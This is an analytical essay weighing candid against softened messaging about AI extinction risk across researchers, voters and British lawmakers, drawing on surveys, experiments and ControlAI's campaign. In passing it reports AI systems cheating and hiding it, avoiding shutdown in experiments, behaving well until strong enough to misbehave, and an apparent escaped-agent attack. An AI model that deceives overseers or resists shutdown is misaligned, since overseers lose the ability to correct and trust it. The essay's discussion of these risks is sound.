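Alice, Bob and Carol all set out to work on alignment. None of them came because of deepfakes or biased software, so if Wentworth is right, candid recruitment doesn't prevent the drift towards easier problems. His account supports the claim that people and money go to work that shows visible results. Softened recruitment would probably make the drift worse. Carol glimpsed the hard problem before she turned away from it, but someone who had only heard about hospital software might never see it.

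He offers little evidence that most of the field is searching in the wrong place, saying he takes this mostly as given and referring readers elsewhere for the arguments. A later reviewer objected that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of participants in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The reviewer also thought much of what he criticised was sensible prioritisation, because effort is worth more where progress is possible. A second reviewer found his account of flinching and recruitment insightful, but believed people with good research taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity.

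Others disputed how widespread the problem was. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had praised, shared some of his concerns but thought it silly to dismiss mainstream research wholesale, and considered work on debate vitally important. Another commenter said that the researchers they knew at Redwood, ARC and the model-testing organisation METR did work that looked useful for the big problem. The commenter thought these researchers were clever and cared about the problem, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help. The commenter acknowledged that things might be very different in academia or among MATS participants, where a recruitment problem would be most likely to appear.

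### Judging the work by its content

Defenders of softened messaging can reply that a recruit's motives hardly matter. In a discussion of university research groups, one commenter argued that much work relevant to existential risk is done for other reasons, and that some of it is more relevant than work by people trying to prevent a catastrophe. The commenter wanted the AI safety movement to judge research by its technical content instead of its motivation, partly so that funding could expand.

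This is true of finished research. A method that reliably detects deception in AI systems is equally useful whether its inventor feared extinction or wanted a better customer-service program. But motives affect what a researcher does next when a result could lead to either a more dangerous problem or a more profitable one.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge relevance from the content alone. In the same discussion, someone who had spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites said the work was fairly easy to summarise, but the motivations were hard to figure out. One participant thought safety people should be able to infer what was left unstated. Another answered that in machine learning, authors are responsible for explaining why readers should care, and can write a blog post if they can't do this in the paper.

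Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have tried to supply the missing explanations. The 2021 paper that discussed competent errors divides safety research into robustness, alignment, monitoring (such as detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour) and systemic safety (wider dangers in how people handle AI, such as cyberattacks). They open it with familiar disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and Chernobyl, and say that they emphasise long-term risks. The 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika is much more direct. It discusses existential risk from its first page, lists eight ways AI could contribute to it, and connects established research topics to them. For example, research on detecting anomalies might reveal that an AI has developed a goal nobody gave it. Research on "trojans", hidden instructions that make a model misbehave only in chosen circumstances, might help people catch an AI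 that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a form, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to analyse how their own papers bear on existential risk.

They argue that safety research can be useful without a direct link to a particular catastrophe, because it can make safety features cheaper, improve a field's habits, or give officials something ready to use in a crisis. They also argue that waiting for dangerous systems to arrive would be a mistake, citing an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development.

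But if such indirect benefits count, a researcher could connect almost any topic to extinction. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly guard against this by asking researchers to consider how important and neglected a problem is and whether progress is likely, and to measure whether a method improves safety more than general ability. Hendrycks later co-authored *Safetywashing*, which warns that plausible verbal arguments are a poor guide to what safety research achieves. That warning also applies to many of the links in his earlier papers. Those links are good reasons to investigate a topic, but they don't show that the student's work on pixels will make anyone safer from a superintelligent system.

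The papers show that someone can start from a mainstream subject and be open about existential risk. They also make it easier for recruits to change priorities once inside the field. A researcher who already knows how to attack image software can read about AI supervisors and apply the same skills to them. But someone has to tell recruits that the larger problem exists, so a speaker who counts on them changing direction later must eventually be candid, preferably before they spend five years on a doctorate.

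### When newcomers crowd out earlier work

Even if most recruits stay with the milder problem, work on extinction risk needn't shrink. Suppose 60 of 100 safety researchers work on extinction risk, and a mild pitch brings in another 200 people, 20 of whom later switch to extinction risk. The number of researchers working on it rises from 60 to 80, while their share of the field falls from 60% to about 27%.

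If funding grows with the field, the pitch has helped. If there are only 100 paid posts and funders fill them without regard to topic, only about 27 will go to people working on extinction risk, and the pitch will have done serious harm. Funders who can tell the topics apart could avoid this, but the benchmark studies suggest that the label alone won't help them do so. Neither Wentworth nor Ren and colleagues provide the figures on grants and posts by topic needed to decide which case is closer to reality.

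### Whom candid pitches attract

A candid warning can also recruit people who make things worse. Someone convinced that AI could kill everyone may decide that careful people should build it first. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, concern about safety played at least some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Five of its 17 experts thought the existence of these companies was probably bad, since they may have brought powerful AI closer and started a race. Daniel Filan, a researcher, said that if the three biggest oil companies all had founders who were very worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong."

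If the companies have increased the danger, this may be the most harmful recruitment in the movement's history, and the people recruited had taken the strongest warnings seriously. Another interviewee thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because the release of ChatGPT gave the public experience of AI and got policymakers interested. The founders might also have built AI companies without the warnings.

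Candid pitches may also appeal mostly to people already inclined to agree. Eight of the experts considered the AI safety movement too insular, and some of them blamed its jargon or its neglect of academia and the social sciences. Four thought some advocates put outsiders off with extreme or strange views, and four worried that members relied too much on the opinions of a few leaders. A movement that recruits only people who find its arguments immediately convincing will have few members who can spot the mistakes in them. But David Krueger, another researcher, thought people were too afraid of phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and good at getting attention.

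The interviews are weak evidence about whom a candid pitch drives away, because everyone interviewed was at least partly persuaded that AI poses an existential risk. They also didn't include anyone from MIRI, the organisation most closely associated with blunt warnings, although several of the experts criticised it.

Recruiters can reduce the risk of encouraging people to build AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the argument that a team with pure motives must race ahead of its competitors. They answer that the team probably couldn't keep a large lead, and that the same resources might do more good in safety research. A recruiter who agrees can say so in the pitch. A student who hears only that the race to superintelligence is dangerous may conclude that the right response is to win it. Soares's sample sentence about the race also includes the point that humanity shouldn't be running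 it.

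## Whether candid warnings persuade

Hobbhahn advised against opening with existential risk partly because academics took him less seriously when he did. Soares urges people to be blunt partly because he thinks blunt warnings work better. An advocate who opens with deepfakes instead gives up some honesty, which at least makes people more willing to listen if Hobbhahn is right but achieves nothing if Soares is.

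Both could be right, since they mostly had different listeners in mind. A conference author, a voter and a member of Parliament know different things about AI and can do different things about it. The answer also depends on what counts as persuasion. People can enjoy a warning without believing it, or believe it without acting on it, and most of the available studies measure only one of these responses.

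### Machine learning researchers

Defenders of softened messaging can cite a small pilot study from December 2022. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 randomly selected authors from leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Combining the three ratings gave this order, from most to least preferred:

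1. Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (the introduction and first three posts)
2. Vael Gates's talk on how researchers see the future of AI
3. Sam Bowman's case for language researchers to engage with safety
4. John Schulman's discussion of common arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard
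8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from AI systems that seek power

In written comments, participants often said they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. They wanted evidence and to hear from AI researchers. Gates and Burns concluded that material popular with effective altruists may not work on this audience.

The ranking is less reliable than it appears. The same people read everything in a fixed sequence, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts, so one item could have influenced their view of the next. They could also see who had written each piece, and one commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped to find out how much the writers' status affected the result. Another calculated that the gap between the top two items on the liking question, 5.7 against 5.4, could easily be due to chance.

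A more basic problem is that the ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. A researcher could give them top marks and carry on as before, and an essay unrelated to AI risk might have won. The runner-up also makes it hard to conclude that researchers won't listen to talk of extinction. Gates's talk is about alignment and existential risk throughout, according to a commenter who had skimmed it, yet participants liked it nearly as much as Steinhardt's posts. They may have objected less to the subject than to hearing a philosopher's argument about it.

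Gates's talk drew on interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, nearly all selected from submissions to two large conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on both. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work.

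That is an impressive result for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be small. Participants were also reporting to the project that had interviewed them. During the interviews, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their minds about something, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed theirs. Only 13 of the 55 who discussed working on alignment were potentially interested in doing so.

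Both sides can cite these interviews. Gates told researchers plainly that advanced AI could be dangerous, which supports the case for candour. But the questions were about the premises of the argument that AI could cause extinction, which is roughly where Hobbhahn recommends starting. The researchers also had a long private conversation in which to raise objections, and few advocates get that much time with a minister.

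*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, one of the arguments for that concern. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

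People who knew the safety literature were less dismissive of it. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The causation may also go the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge, who would be both knowledgeable and worried even if reading had no effect on anyone else. The link was modest in any case. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and so accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

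Field's survey also contained a small experiment, which gives a better test of persuasion. Participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were:

- Russell's summary of the worries about alignment;
- Bill Joy's older warning, which concentrates on other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
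- a *Wired* article on the malicious use of AI that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. The four passages had similar effects, though participants found Russell's the most convincing.

This result is disappointing for anyone hoping to win over experts with the right five-minute reading. It doesn't clearly support softening either, because the experts who read about catastrophe did not react noticeably worse than those whose article avoided the subject. But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. About 90% of the 1,090 people Field emailed never replied, and they may be harder to persuade.

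### The public

The evidence for softening looks stronger among ordinary voters. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. The researchers work at the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

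Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A theme "performed" well if people often picked its messages as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children did well more consistently than any others. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

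This kind of method ranks messages against one another, so one theme would have come first and another last whether all 18 messages had moved people to act or none had. Participants didn't have to sign or send anything, and they didn't report whether they now thought AI was more dangerous. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could also lower a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme would have scored about zero without a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, but that line lowered its score. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only a few of the possible messages.

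The test also gives little support to advocates who lead with bioterrorism. Jobs was the most popular topic, while weapons of mass destruction drew only modest interest. Trippenbach and colleagues think current fears about global security probably raised even that score.

They offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to persuade. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the authors admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI. They also note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letters and the Bletchley Park summit, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

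Yet many people accept the warning when pollsters ask about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of the public say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* cited another in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. But candid warnings have mostly failed to move AI up people's list of priorities. In the Seismic Foundation's own survey of five countries, the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

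Trippenbach and colleagues therefore recommend starting with harms that people already care about, and using the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help against a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the pressure could fade once governments have introduced parental controls or age limits for chatbots, and they think campaigners would have to deliberately connect the familiar harms to wider reforms. Soares and Yudkowsky expect this kind of outcome, arguing that softened messages lead to the wrong remedies.

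A theme that does well in a survey may also do badly in a real campaign. The PauseAI campaigner who got nowhere with the artists' group recalled that PauseAI's several media campaigns about copyright hadn't attracted much attention either. The campaigner came to think that PauseAI should make extinction the main message of everything it did. Copyright isn't quite the same theme as jobs, and PauseAI may have run poor campaigns. Still, preferring one message to three others on a screen takes a busy person very little effort, so it may not show that the message would work in a campaign.

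Researchers and activists who work on present harms worry that talk of extinction will draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with 10,800 participants. People who had encountered apocalyptic warnings remained just as alert to present threats, and participants consistently prioritized those threats over existential ones. When Hoes announced the result, she contrasted present dangers with "sci-fi doom". The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls that phrase obnoxious, and adds that if Hoes was biased, it was against those who warn of extinction, whom her finding helps.

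This removes one argument for softening, since advocates can apparently warn of extinction without drawing attention away from other people's concerns. It doesn't fully answer Deborah Raji's fear that existential warnings would distract lawmakers, because a committee can hold only so many hearings, even if members of the public can worry about several dangers at once. Hoes suitably limited her claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

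### A dinner and a book

Soares bases his case mostly on what he has seen in private. He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest warning they gave was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he feared AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and that he thought this could start in as little as three years.

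The story shows that cautious speakers can badly underestimate a listener, but nobody at the table persuaded the official, who already had his fears when he arrived. He was also only one politician, at a dinner where people had come to talk about AI. Others have told Soares that such officials probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and Soares isn't free to share the details that might settle the question. He reports that the other guests were surprised and have spoken more bluntly in later meetings, with what seemed to him good results.

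Soares has firmer evidence from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the extremely candid warning he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before publication, they sent the book to people who might endorse it. Soares recalls that they approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time.

Soares explains how he got this sample. Most of the famous people he and Yudkowsky emailed without an introduction didn't reply. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some of them praised the book privately. Almost everyone they reached through a remote personal connection reacted well, and most of those people endorsed the book. Soares and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

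The five-out-of-seven result therefore comes from the group that responded best, or nearly best. It is still surprising that a retired general and former White House staff endorsed anything with that title. One of the people involved said in the discussion that "You usually just can't find cherries like those," so the endorsements would have been surprising even if the authors had picked only the best.

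However, endorsing a book doesn't mean accepting its conclusion, and the endorsements that Soares and Yudkowsky reproduce vary. Jon Wolfsthal, a former adviser to the US president on national security, wrote that the book makes a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, said only that the authors raise an incredibly serious issue. Jack Shanahan, the general who gave the qualified statement, was sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, but said his doubt might be a failure of imagination and wanted prudent steps against the worst case.

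Shanahan's answer may be the most encouraging for candid speakers. He heard the most extreme version of the claim, disagreed with it, and still thought its authors deserved serious attention. Defenders of softening would have expected him to dismiss them as cranks. But he had a whole book to consider, and a speaker with ten minutes can't assume the same patience. When Soares wrote about this in 2025, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately was willing to do so publicly.

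### The British experiment in bluntness

ControlAI has tried candid warnings on politicians more systematically than anyone else. It began contacting and briefing British lawmakers about extinction risk in late 2024. By February 2026, Alfour reported, it had briefed more than 150, and 112 had backed its campaign. He wrote that AI policy experts were wrong when they warned beforehand that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and when some of them advised ControlAI to stick to current issues.

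He blamed their advice on "The Spectre", his name for a habit of the whole AI safety movement rather than any person or group. For ten years, he argued, the movement had kept coming up with clever, defensible projects that did not involve telling the public and politicians about extinction. He divided the work of changing policy into getting lawmakers' attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them to act, and thought persuading them was the easiest. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard of superintelligence, but once they had, he said, they naturally cared about staying alive.

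A critic in the discussion counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650, among the 112. The rest were in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one had made a speech on superintelligence. The other four had said nothing about AI that the critic could find, or had commented only on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. A parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots, dated 3 February, had signatures from 33 MPs. The critic took this to mean that plenty of MPs dislike AI and that getting 35 of them to sign something isn't very hard.

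That comparison also weakens the case for softening, because ControlAI's campaign about extinction had attracted about as many MPs as a motion about chatbots. But the campaign took more than a year of meetings, while the motion seems to have taken only weeks. Signing such a motion is also a very small commitment.

The lawmakers signed a statement that was milder than the candid briefings. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It then praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign it without personally believing that AI might kill everyone.

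Alfour replied that he hadn't been writing a report on ControlAI's impact, only trying to show that politicians could hear about extinction, which the experts had denied. He seems to be right that they can. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, among its supporters, and its campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. But Alfour had also written in the post that his approach worked and the alternatives didn't, and showing that would require a comparison.

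lgonza and a co-author, both members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, attempted part of a comparison in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* They counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, which suggests about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. They estimated that about 48.5% of lawmakers signed after a meeting, excluding those who already supported the campaign or signed without one. That is lower than the three in four that a reader might infer from Alfour's figures, but still high for a stranger with an alarming message. About three full-time staff did the outreach.

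In one comparison with eight other British campaigns, ControlAI was judged among the fastest at winning legislators' support. The nearest equivalent was Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or some 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 supporters in 16 months come to about 94 a year, but that includes members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only Westminster, as the Zero Hour figure does, the rate is about 70 a year. A campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union gained 87 MPs in a year, though many of them already supported the cause.

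lgonza and the co-author disclose that some ControlAI staff founded their group and that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. Their figures still make it hard to claim that talk of extinction makes a campaign impossible. But none of the eight other campaigns was a softened campaign about AI, so the comparison can't show whether ControlAI would have won more supporters with a milder message.

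### What the supporters did next

In the comments on Alfour's post, one commenter suggested that information may be enough to persuade someone to sign a vague statement, which the commenter considered a "fake" political action. In the commenter's view, a real action, such as passing a law that stops companies from making money, requires lawmakers to accept the whole worldview behind it. Alfour replied that he wanted to build up a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

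Some more concrete action has followed. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The Commons hadn't considered it when lgonza wrote in May.

Sobel went further in September. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported that ControlAI had drafted a bill for him to introduce. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would make developing superintelligent AI a crime and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep such systems under human control, and compared one to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

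This is much more than a signature, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support, and MPs often introduce them mainly to draw attention to an issue. Senator Bernie Sanders was expected to introduce a similar bill in the United States, but it seemed unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. Candid briefings have therefore led to draft laws with serious content, but none has been enacted, and the test the commenter had in mind has not yet taken place.

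Supporters may also want things that ControlAI's staff don't. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords and a leader of the campaign, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that AI companies are racing towards a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and included "serious and significant investment" in British AI in her definition of success. Her warning is compatible with that investment if the money goes to specialised systems. Still, a lawmaker can accept a candid warning and make plans that would worry the person who gave it.

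### Braver speakers or better machines

In his 2025 exchange with Soares, Shlegeris said that opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely" because AI had become more capable. On this view, officials are more willing to listen because they have seen what the systems can do, and blunt speakers have had a friendlier reception mainly because of their timing.

Soares thought this effect was real but overrated, and gave three reasons:

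- He began meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and they were already receptive enough to make him propose the book to Yudkowsky. The dinner also took place before two releases that changed the conversation, OpenAI's o3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
- Stories of AI systems cheating and hiding it, and experiments in which they sometimes avoided shutdown, had done at least as much to change minds as gains in ability.
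- Somebody had to put those stories and experiments in front of members of Congress. He guessed that the people doing this were a big part of the reason for the shift, especially the blunt ones.

His dates are weak evidence against Shlegeris. By the summer of 2023, ChatGPT had been out for more than half a year, and hundreds of experts had just signed the statement on extinction. Officials could have been responding to both. His point about cheating and shutdown also partly supports Shlegeris, because a system has to be fairly capable before it can cheat and hide it.

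The third reason is better, and it fits what happened in Britain. Berger told Ahmed she couldn't believe how far she had to scroll through her news to find reports of the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Lawmakers evidently don't learn about even a very alarming event unless someone tells them. Someone also has to explain what it means, because a politician could see an escaped AI agent as an ordinary failure that calls for better security.

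ControlAI's timing rules out one version of the capabilities explanation, because it had gathered its first 112 supporters by February, before the attack in July. At the end of July, Ahmed was still giving the total as more than 125, about the same as in May. That doesn't look like a rush of new supporters, although a journalist may have used an old figure, and signatures could have come later. More gradual progress in AI during 2025 and early 2026 could still have made the briefings more convincing, and ControlAI's count can't separate that effect from the effect of the briefings themselves.

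The explanations are also compatible. Blunt warnings may achieve little until AI looks capable, and even then few votes may change if everyone who understands the danger talks about deepfakes instead.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

A campaign group could separate the effects of candour and AI capabilities by randomly dividing lawmakers whom nobody had briefed into three groups. The first would hear a candid briefing about extinction, the second would hear an equally long and polished briefing about bioterrorism or fraud, and the third would wait a year for a briefing. All three would see the same news about AI in the meantime.

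Researchers would then record each lawmaker's public actions over that year, such as speeches, sponsored bills and votes, and ask each what they thought was the greatest danger from AI. If Shlegeris is right, the lawmakers who were still waiting should move about as far as the others. If Soares is right, those who heard the candid briefing should stay clearly ahead of both other groups. Candour might instead make a difference only after a frightening new development, which would suggest that both men are partly right.

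The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20% of lawmakers acted after a candid briefing and 10% after a softened one. Researchers would detect that difference about four times in five with 200 lawmakers in each group, but would miss it more often than not with 50. Since many lawmakers would refuse a meeting, the organisers would probably need to recruit from several parliaments. Lawmakers also talk to one another, so a candid warning could easily reach someone in the softened group who was supposed to hear only about fraud.

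Choosing the speakers would be awkward too. Someone who mainly fears extinction would have to hide that fear from the lawmakers who hear the softened warning, which is what the critics object to. The organisers could instead find speakers whose chief worry is bioterrorism. But those speakers wouldn't be holding anything back, so the experiment couldn't test Soares's claim that listeners notice when a speaker does.

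Even a perfect experiment comparing the two briefings wouldn't settle whether softening is dishonest. Suppose the softened briefing won twice as many supporters, and most of them said afterwards that the speaker's greatest fear was bioterrorism. If the speaker's greatest fear was in fact extinction, the speaker misled them, and the larger number of supporters only means that more people acted on a false impression. Winning more supporters wouldn't show that the blunt briefing was honest either, since a speaker who exaggerated the danger might win the most.
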